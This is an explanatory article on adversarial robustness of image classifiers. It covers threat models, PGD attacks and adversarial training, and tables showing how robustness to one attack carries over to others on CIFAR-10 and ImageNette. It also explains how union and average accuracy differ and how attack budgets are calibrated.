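# Testing whether robustness to one attack carries over to others, and measuring what a model forgets

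## What is robust accuracy, and why measure it against more than one attack?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an adversarial attack.

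Defenders rarely know every attack in advance, and a classifier that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts.

### Threat models and budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is the set of alterations an attacker may make. The budget, written ε, limits the size of an alteration. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets small enough that no allowed alteration should change an image's true label.

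In the two most common threat models, the attacker adds noise to the image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers (one each for red, green and blue at every pixel), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, no single number may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 threat model, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. For images of this size, RobustBench sets ε to 8/255 for ℓ∞, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, and to 0.5 for ℓ2.

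These two limits allow different changes. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 size 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 attacker who changes only one number can move it by half the brightness range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so even with these similar-sounding limits, a defence against one attack carries no automatic guarantee against the other.

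### Finding an altered image, and training on it

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker has full access to the model. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point near it, and computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For each colour value the gradient shows whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction. If the step leads outside the threat model, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted one (this is the projection), and then repeats. For ℓ∞ noise, one round is

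x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

where x is the current image, α the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and Π the projection.

This search is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated images with higher loss could exist.

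The same search is the core of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the alteration and y for the correct label. The trainer attacks each image in a batch with a few rounds of PGD, then updates the model on the attacked versions. It generates new alterations for the next batch because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer fool it. The 2017 model correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attack its makers tried. By March 2021, the top ℓ∞ entry on RobustBench stood at 66.56%.

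The maximum in that formula runs over one threat model. Nothing in the objective rewards the model for resisting an alteration outside it.

### Twelve attacks

A dozen attacks recur in the literature on cross-attack robustness. Two are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise attacks, and a third, StAdv, moves pixels instead of adding noise to them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give each pixel position a small displacement and take its colour from the displaced position in the original image. If that position falls between pixels, they blend the four nearest ones. A penalty keeps neighbouring displacements similar, so the picture bends smoothly. Their motivating example is an image shifted by one pixel, which looks the same to a person but is far from the original in ℓ2 distance.

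ReColor, introduced as ReColorAdv in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), changes colours across the whole image. It applies a single function to all pixels, so every pixel of a given red turns into the same new shade. This uniform change preserves shading and outlines, so the attack can shift colours further than pixel-by-pixel noise can before the change becomes noticeable. The usual version limits the shift to 0.06 along each of the three axes of CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences.

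The other eight come from ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues built for attacks a defender has not seen in training. They wrote nineteen attacks and chose eight as the core set because they were diverse and effective. Each attack applies a fixed effect, such as falling snow, with adjustable settings. PGD searches for the settings that most mislead the model, and the budget limits how large the settings may be.

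| Attack | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| Gabor | covers parts of the image with patches of rippled noise |
| Snow | adds snowflakes and tunes the intensity of each |
| Pixel | averages the colour within square blocks, with a separate strength for each block |
| JPEG | perturbs the image in its compressed JPEG form, then decodes it |
| Elastic | warps the image with a smoothed field of displacements |
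| Wood | overlays concentric waves that resemble wood grain |
| Glitch | greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons and tunes their fill and the brightness of their borders |

Elastic is adapted from StAdv and is the only one of the eight attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues did not devise themselves. The twelve attacks are therefore not independent samples of what an attacker might do, and resisting both StAdv and Elastic is weaker evidence of broad robustness than resisting two unrelated attacks.

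### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every alteration the threat model permits, but Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is intractable for realistic networks. When one attack fails on an image, another permitted alteration might still fool the model. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. This is why many evaluations rely on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

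With several attacks there are two common ways to reach a single number. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set, so an image counts only if it survives them all. Suppose a model labels five images correctly when nobody has altered them, and then faces attacks A and B:

| Image | Under attack A | Under attack B | Survives both |
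|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | no |
| 2 | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | yes |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The average is 60%, which is respectable in this field, but the union is only 20%. If both attacks had broken only images 1 and 2, the average and the union would both be 60%. The average is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which images each attack breaks. The union is at most the lowest of the separate robust accuracies and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. The table shows the worst case, 100% − 40% − 40% = 20%.

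Real models show gaps at least as wide. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ2 attacks alone. Its accuracy was 69.7% under ℓ2 noise, 44.94% under ReColor, 28.41% under ℓ∞ noise and 2.08% under StAdv. The union accuracy was 1.24%, so an attacker free to choose among the four methods could defeat the model on almost every image. The average accuracy was 36.28%, which would make the model look moderately robust if reported alone.

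Union accuracy is the better guide to that kind of attacker, who needs only one success. But a single very strong attack can bring it close to zero, and it then gives almost no information about the other attacks. For example, a union accuracy of 1.24% is compatible with either very high or very low accuracy under ReColor. Adding an attack to the set can only lower the union or leave it unchanged, whereas adding an easy one raises the average. When Dai and colleagues tested a similar ℓ2-trained model on all twelve attacks, the average was higher than before, at 44.25%, and the union was lower, at 0.10%. Glitch alone, under which the model kept 80.30% accuracy, accounts for a good part of that higher average.

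### The two datasets

Researchers in this field usually test on CIFAR-10. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it as a labelled subset of a collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) have 1,000 test images each.

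ImageNette has ten classes too, but its images are full-sized photographs. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and develops deep learning, assembled it from ImageNet, a far larger photo collection, so that he could test ideas without waiting for models to train on all of ImageNet. He chose classes that are easy to tell apart, including tench (a fish), church, chain saw, French horn and parachute. The dataset comes at full size and in two smaller versions, whose shorter sides measure 320 and 160 pixels. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images. There is no separate test set, so researchers have to test on the validation images. An older split, still in use, has only 500 validation images, so if a study doesn't name the version, readers can't tell how many images its percentages are based on.

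### Three questions about more than one attack

"Is this model robust to several attacks?" can mean three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the model resists attacks that weren't used in its training, which researchers call unforeseen robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark tests this by barring defenders from using the test attacks while building the defence. The ℓ2-trained model did badly on this measure, scoring 2.08% under StAdv.

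Multi-attack robustness concerns attacks that the defender knows and trains on together. Two simple methods date from 2019. In MAX training, the trainer runs every attack on each image and keeps the one that produces the highest loss; in AVG training, the model learns from all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes both and proposes a third method, which merges the threat models into a single PGD search. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports a clear trade-off between robustness to different attack types, and an amount of training computation that rises in proportion to the number of types. When Dai and colleagues trained on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor together, MAX and AVG had nearly the same average accuracy, at 54.18% and 54.5%. MAX had higher union accuracy, at 37.44% to 30.39%, as expected,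 since it always trains on the worst case. MAX took about 61 hours to train and AVG about 52.

A defender can update an existing model for a new attack instead of retraining from scratch, but the model may lose some of its old robustness. Dai and colleagues call this practice continual robust training. They briefly trained their ℓ2-trained classifier further on StAdv alone. Accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.08% to 54.5%, while accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. The average over these two attacks rose by about 14 percentage points, so tracking only the average would have hidden the loss of about a third of the model's original accuracy under ℓ2 noise.

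Papers often use "transfer" to mean that robustness to one attack carries over to another, but the word has an older use in the same field. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no direct access to the target model and instead makes an adversarial example for a different model, hoping that it also fools the target. The kind of attack stays the same, whereas testing whether robustness carries over means changing the kind of attack and keeping the model. Laidlaw and Feizi drew this distinction when they compared defences across noise, colour and spatial attacks. Accuracy under transfer attacks can't be used as a measure of robustness to other kinds of attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% when the attacker had full access, but neither figure measures its accuracy against attacks that bend the image or change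 its colours.

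## How is a table of training attacks against test attacks built, and what do such tables show?

To test whether robustness to one attack carries over to others, researchers train a separate model on each attack and run every attack on every model. They record the results in a transfer table, with one row per training attack and one column per test attack.

### Building and reading a transfer table

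The researchers fix a budget for each attack and keep the dataset, network design and training schedule the same, so that the models differ only in the attack they trained on. They adversarially train each model from scratch on one attack. To test a model against each attack, they generate new alterations for that model, since reusing another model's would measure transfer attacks instead. Twelve attacks therefore require twelve trained models and 144 rounds of testing.

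*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, contains a very small example of such a table. They trained one CIFAR-10 model on ℓ∞ noise, with a budget of 4/255, and another on ℓ1 noise. An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes to the image, so the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels.

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ noise | Under ℓ1 noise |
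|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 noise | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

The diagonal cells, 71.0% and 66.2%, give each model's accuracy against the attack it was trained on. Each row shows how well one model's training carries over to other attacks. The ℓ1-trained model, for example, keeps 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise. Each column shows how well models with different training resist the same attack. ℓ1 training helps a good deal against ℓ∞ noise, much more than ℓ∞ training helps against ℓ1 noise.

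Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because every model in a column faces the same attack at the same budget, whereas a high cell in a row may only mean that the test attack is weak. A simple correction is to divide each cell by the diagonal cell in its column, which is the score of the model trained on that attack. Transfer between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ is still asymmetric after this correction. The ℓ1-trained model reaches 75% of the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, while the ℓ∞-trained model reaches 25% of the ℓ1-trained model's accuracy under ℓ1 noise.

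The undefended model scores zero under both attacks, so the other models' scores must come from adversarial training. Without a row for the undefended model, readers couldn't tell whether robustness had carried over or the attack was one that almost any model would resist.

### An early systematic case: 32 attacks on ImageNet

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applied this design on a much larger scale. Earlier work had mostly tested each attack at a single budget and on smaller images. Kang and colleagues used five types of attack, each at six or seven budgets that doubled at each step, for 32 attacks in all.

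| Attack type | What the budget limits | Range of budgets |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the change to any one colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 1 to 32 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 150 to 4,800 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all changes | 9,562.5 to 612,000 |
| JPEG | the change to any one number in the image's JPEG form | 0.03125 to 1 |
| Elastic | the displacement of any pixel, before smoothing | 0.25 to 16 |

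The models were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design for image recognition, trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes at 224 by 224 pixels. During training, each attack used a random budget between zero and that model's maximum. Most types of attack ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, while Elastic ran for 30 and 100. Each test attack had to push the image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracy levels in this study aren't comparable with those from less restricted attacks.

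Robustness to elastic deformation, which warps the image, carried over poorly. Models trained on it resisted elastic attacks better than any other type. Training with an elastic budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under the stronger elastic attacks but lowered it under all the other types. A study with one budget per attack could have missed this effect, which only appears as the elastic budget grows. However, Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps were enough to find the worst deformation.

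Kang and colleagues also compared ℓ2 training with ℓ∞ training, pairing the ℓ2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with the ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 16. The ℓ2-trained models did slightly worse under ℓ∞ attacks and better under all the others. They took this as some evidence that ℓ2 noise is better for training, although ℓ∞ noise was more common.

Both findings depend on a sensible range of budgets. Kang and colleagues wanted the smallest training budget to leave accuracy close to that of an undefended model, and the largest attacks to do serious damage or confuse a person. To show the effect of a poorly chosen range, they also printed the grid without the small ℓ1, Elastic and JPEG budgets and the large ℓ∞ and ℓ2 ones. There, ℓ1 looks like a stronger attack than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG, and training on other attacks seems almost useless against Elastic. The full grid contradicts both impressions. For example,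 it shows that training on other attacks does protect against weak Elastic attacks.

### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues used more types of attack, but only one budget for each. They trained one CIFAR-10 model against each of the twelve attacks described earlier. All the models used the WideResNet-28-10 network design and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The budgets were the usual ones for ℓ2, ℓ∞, and ReColor, 0.05 for StAdv, and the benchmark's "medium" setting for the eight ImageNet-UA attacks. To save time, they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to test against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise.

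The table gives the paper's results as whole percentages, with the diagonal in bold. The last row and last column give averages that leave out the diagonal. These averages were calculated from the paper's unrounded figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Trained on | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor | Gabor | Snow | Pixel | JPEG | Elastic | Wood | Glitch | Kaleid. | Average of other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
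| ℓ2 | **70** | 29 | 1 | 34 | 67 | 25 | 15 | 64 | 45 | 71 | 80 | 30 | 42 |
| ℓ∞ | 59 | **51** | 6 | 56 | 69 | 37 | 21 | 54 | 51 | 64 | 76 | 39 | 48 |
| StAdv | 5 | 0 | **56** | 6 | 18 | 58 | 6 | 11 | 76 | 77 | 54 | 43 | 32 |
| ReColor | 37 | 7 | 0 | **67** | 56 | 37 | 8 | 45 | 36 | 61 | 77 | 32 | 36 |
| Gabor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **92** | 17 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 | **92** | 7 | 1 | 15 | 31 | 48 | 22 | 14 |
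| Pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 58 | 37 | **88** | 2 | 15 | 38 | 68 | 16 | 22 |
| JPEG | 56 | 22 | 1 | 35 | 69 | 21 | 11 | **73** | 40 | 74 | 78 | 28 | 39 |
| Elastic | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 54 | 9 | 11 | **79** | 73 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Wood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 34 | **93** | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| Glitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 49 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 32 | **91** | 17 | 15 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 43 | 34 | **92** | 15 |
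| Average of other 11 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 53 | 58 | 26 | 26 |

Each diagonal cell is the highest in its column, so no model resisted an attack better than the model trained on it. The diagonal averages 78.8%, and the other 132 cells average 25.9%.

Robustness to other attacks varies widely with the training attack. The ℓ∞-trained model averages 48% under the eleven attacks it never trained on, and the Gabor-trained model averages 10%. A high score on the diagonal does not indicate broad robustness. The six models that scored above 88% under their own attack (Gabor, Snow, Pixel, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope) have the six lowest averages under the others. The Gabor-trained model, for example, scored 92.39% under Gabor and 0.30% under ℓ2 noise. A plausible reason is that each of these attacks adds one recognisable effect, which a network can learn to ignore without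 becoming less sensitive to anything else.

StAdv is the hardest test attack in the table to resist without training on it. The best score by a model that hadn't was 7.50%. ℓ∞ noise is nearly as hard. Of the models not trained on it, only those trained on ℓ2, JPEG or ReColor scored above 0.1%. Glitch and Wood look easy to resist, but the table has no row for an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much of the 58% average under Glitch comes from adversarial training. For the same reason, it can't confirm Kang and colleagues' finding that training on one attack may harm robustness to another. This kind of doubt is more serious for Dai and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, because the attack budgets there were weak.

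For some pairs of attacks, robustness carries over much better in one direction than the other. StAdv and Elastic both bend the image, and the StAdv-trained model scored 76.02% under Elastic, close to the specialist's 79.47%. But the Elastic-trained model scored only 7.50% under StAdv, where the specialist scored 56.22%. Transfer between ℓ2 noise and JPEG is more even, which makes sense because the JPEG attack also adds a kind of noise. The ℓ2-trained model reached 87% of the specialist's accuracy under JPEG, and the JPEG-trained model reached 81% of the specialist's under ℓ2.

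Off-diagonal cells, including those behind the gap between StAdv and Elastic, can evidently depend a great deal on the details of training. Dai and colleagues also trained models with a penalty, weighted by λ, on how far an attack can move the network's raw output scores. The table above covers λ = 0. For models trained on Elastic, accuracy under StAdv was 7.50% at λ = 0, 51.42% at 0.1, 17.64% at 0.2 and 40.11% at 0.5, while accuracy under Elastic hardly moved. Results vary even without the penalty. Another ℓ2-trained model in the same paper had 44.94% accuracy under ReColor, 11 points higher than the one in this table.

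The two studies also differ on which noise is best for training. In Dai and colleagues' table, the ℓ∞-trained model beats the ℓ2-trained one under seven of the ten remaining attacks and loses only under JPEG, Wood and Glitch. The table uses only one training budget for each noise, so it can't settle the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, who compared whole ranges of budgets. Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞ budget may be the more demanding of the two, as clean accuracy was 85.53% after ℓ∞ training and 91.08% after ℓ2 training.

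No model trained on a single attack had a union accuracy above 1.31% over the twelve attacks, and seven of the models scored zero. The ℓ∞-trained model scored 1.31% and also had the highest average.

### Tables from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a more recent variant of this table in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They assembled 21 attacks, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise and many of the ImageNet-UA effects. They started from a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted ℓ∞ noise, fine-tuned it for three epochs on individual attacks, and recorded how accuracy changed under the others. Each cell therefore shows a change in accuracy rather than the accuracy itself, which an ordinary transfer table would show.

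Their matrix is also asymmetric: fine-tuning on noise improved robustness to most of the other effects, but fine-tuning on most of those effects reduced robustness to noise. Dai and colleagues' table has the same pattern. Their two noise-trained models average about 50% under the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, while of the eight models trained on those attacks, all but the JPEG-trained one scored below 1.5% under ℓ2 noise.

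However, individual cells of Wang and colleagues' matrix may be unreliable. Fine-tuning on Pixel lowered accuracy under Pixel itself, which suggests that the model's accuracy had not yet stabilized after three epochs. In a separate experiment on photographs of house numbers, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was unstable for about the first six epochs of fine-tuning.

Outside image recognition, two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which makes small changes throughout the detector's input, with MalGuise, which makes a few changes to a program that keep its structure intact. Training on MalGuise gave the detectors no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise, even when the PGD training budget was raised from 2/255 to 8/255.

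*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that robustness carries over almost perfectly between PGD and FGSM in models that predict loan defaults. This is expected, because FGSM is essentially PGD with a single large step. The two attacks search differently but make nearly the same kind of alteration, so the result has little bearing on whether robustness carries over between unrelated attacks.

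The credit-scoring results are also odd, because logistic regression models scored higher when trained and tested on attacked data (ROC AUC of about 0.947) than when trained and tested on unaltered data (0.904). ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random loan from one class above a random loan from the other. A real worst-case attack should make the task harder. Perhaps the alterations revealed the correct label, and the models learned to read it from them.

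### Why robustness can fail to carry over in principle

The empty cells in these tables could result from flaws in current training methods or from a conflict that no method can remove. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts exist, at least in a simple artificial task.

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

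x₁, …, x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d

Here α is a positive constant. The feature x₀ is strongly correlated with the label, and each of the many other features is weakly correlated with it. With d = 200 and α = 2, for example, η is about 0.14. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 56% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features matches it about 98% of the time.

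Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, about 0.28. This attacker cannot reverse the strong clue, which has size 1, but can shift every faint clue so that, as a group, they look exactly like the faint clues of the opposite label. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can barely change the sum of 200 faint clues, whose sign still matches the label about 97% of the time. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that relies on the faint clues resists the ℓ1 attack.

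Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem shows that no classifier can resist both attacks at these budgets. The average of the two error rates is at least 1/2 for every classifier, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof compares two attacked examples. Take one with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker shift the faint clues. The strong clue still points to +1, while the faint clues now point to −1. Then take one with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip the strong clue. Again the strong clue points to +1 and the faint clues point to −1. The two attacked examples follow exactly the same probability distribution, but their correct labels are opposite. Whenever a classifier's answer is right for one, the same answer is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, so under these two attacks

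accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = 100%

and the average can't exceed 50%. An attacker who searches for something better can only push it lower.

A second theorem concerns ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts of the image. The features lie on a grid, and the strong clue is slightly noisy. Moving the image can carry the strong clue to any of N positions, where it sits among faint clues. The proof shows that the moved examples then look almost the same whichever way the strong clue pointed, so a classifier has trouble telling the two cases apart. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so when N is large it can do little better than guessing. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 faint clues, Tramèr and Boneh found that one classifier can keep its error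 below 10% under noise and another can do so under shifts. They estimated numerically that no single classifier can get its average error over the two below about 42.5%.

These results come from an artificial task, and Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complicated. The conclusion also depends on the budgets. When they cut the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η, they could construct a classifier that gets at least 65% of examples right against both attacks, even with the ℓ1 budget raised from 2 to 3.

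Their CIFAR-10 results show much less conflict between the two kinds of robustness than the near-total conflict in the theorem. The model trained on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ noise, and the ℓ∞-trained model classified only 8.7% of images correctly under both attacks. But a model trained on both together classified 65.7% correctly under both attacks, compared with the 71.0% that the ℓ∞-trained model achieved under noise alone. A zero in a transfer table therefore means that training on one attack did not make the model robust to the other, though a single model may still be able to learn both.

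Transfer tables also don't measure robustness to combined attacks, because each test uses one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split its budget, applying a smaller rotation or shift and then adding a smaller amount of noise. The jointly trained model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

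## How strong should each attack be, and how can different attacks share one score?

Every cell in a transfer table depends on the budget of the test attack, which the evaluator has to choose. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the budget is 0.5 for ℓ2 noise and 0.05 for StAdv. The first number limits changes in colour, and the second limits how far pixels may move. They have different units and no formula converts one into the other, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean StAdv is ten times weaker.

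An evaluator can get almost any result by changing the budget. The ℓ2-trained model in that table classifies 91% of images correctly under StAdv at a budget of zero, which leaves images unaltered, but only 0.8% at a budget of 0.05. An evaluator who wanted to report 40% could find a budget in between that gives roughly that figure. Kaufmann and colleagues found, for example, that one of their ℓ2-trained models seems to defend well against Elastic at small budgets, but testing at large budgets shows that its robustness has not carried over.

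### The same column on two datasets

Dai and colleagues built their twelve-attack table for ImageNette as well as CIFAR-10. They set the ℓ2 budget to 1 on ImageNette and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Three cells from the ℓ2 column of each table show how much the picture changes:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ImageNette, ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Elastic | 1.3% | 77.5% |
| Snow | 0.05% | 71.6% |

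On ImageNette, unlike CIFAR-10, training on Snow or Elastic seems to give nearly as much protection as training on ℓ2 noise itself.

The ImageNette budget is twice the CIFAR-10 budget, but the attack is weaker because the attacker has to spread the budget over a much bigger image. If an attacker changes all n colour values equally, an ℓ2 budget of ε allows a change of ε/√n to each. On CIFAR-10, that is 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 colour values, so a budget of 1 allows about 0.7 of a step. A budget of 3.5 would allow the same change per value as on CIFAR-10.

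The 2019 experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, also suggest that an ℓ2 budget of 1 is weak. They used a colour scale of 0 to 255, where a budget of 1 becomes 255. This falls between the two weakest of their six ℓ2 budgets, 150 and 300. Models trained on ℓ2 noise still scored 85.0% and 83.5% at those budgets, close to the 86.7% that an undefended model scored on unaltered images.

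The simple correction for transfer tables, dividing each cell by the ℓ2-trained model's score, doesn't account for weak attacks. On ImageNette, the Elastic-trained model still reaches 92% of the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy, and the Snow-trained model 85%. As an attack's budget shrinks towards zero, every model's score approaches its clean accuracy, so these ratios approach 100% whatever the models were trained on.

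The weak budget therefore probably explains most of the apparent transfer on ImageNette. Some of the transfer may be real, and ImageNette's easily distinguished classes may also contribute. Repeating the column at a budget of about 3.5, with a row for an undefended model, would do much to separate these explanations.

### Calibrating against a specialist

One remedy is to measure an attack's strength by how well a model can resist it after training on that attack. This idea comes from the first of two versions of Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark paper, written in 2019 by the five researchers who also wrote that year's transfer study. They define the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that any model trained on attack A achieves against A at budget ε. Training may use a budget other than ε, since that sometimes works better. The network design is fixed for each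 dataset, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10.

The unforeseen-robustness score of a model M, called UAR, compares its accuracy with these specialists over six budgets:

UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

In the example table below, the specialist row has the published ℓ2 figures for ImageNet-100, and the model in the next row is invented.

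| ℓ2 budget | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 85.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 19.9 | 399.7 |
| Invented model | 80 | 75 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 250 |
| Ratio | 94% | 90% | 75% | 41% | 8% | 0% | |

The model's UAR is 100 × 250/399.7 = 62.5. Testing only at 150 would have made the model look almost as good as a specialist, and testing only at 2,400 would have made it look nearly useless.

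The six budgets also need to cover a similar range of difficulty for every attack. The range has the same two limits as in the 2019 transfer study, but here they are given as numbers. At the smallest budget, a specialist must score within about 3 points of an undefended model's clean accuracy. At the largest, it must score below 25%, unless the images start to confuse people before then. The researchers then double the budget repeatedly from the smallest to the largest and keep the six values whose specialist accuracies best match those for ℓ∞ noise.

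This procedure works well for Gabor. Across the chosen budgets of 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, specialist accuracy falls from 84.0% to 14.6%, similar to the fall from 84.6% to 12.9% for ℓ∞. The match is poor for Fog, an attack that covers the image with artificial fog. Its specialist still scores 64.7% at the largest budget, so Fog never becomes as hard as the others.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks that the defender should not have trained on: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. An undefended model scored 14.0. Kaufmann and colleagues report that raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32 raised UAR under ℓ∞ noise from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8. A researcher who tested only against ℓ∞ noise would have seen steady improvement. The best ℓ2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7, and training on both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise reached 50.9 with twice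 as much computation.

### Three strength levels and a plain average

The second version of the paper, which introduced the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks, uses a simpler score called UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy). UA2 is the mean accuracy over those eight attacks and doesn't use specialists. Each attack has low, medium and high budgets, and the headline score uses the medium one.

| Attack | Type of limit | ImageNet: low, medium, high | CIFAR-10: low, medium, high |
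|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | ℓ∞ | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Snow | ℓ2 | 10, 15, 25 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Pixel | ℓ2 | 3, 5, 10 | 1, 5, 10 |
| JPEG | ℓ∞ | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 |
| Elastic | ℓ2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Wood | ℓ∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Glitch | ℓ∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | ℓ∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 |

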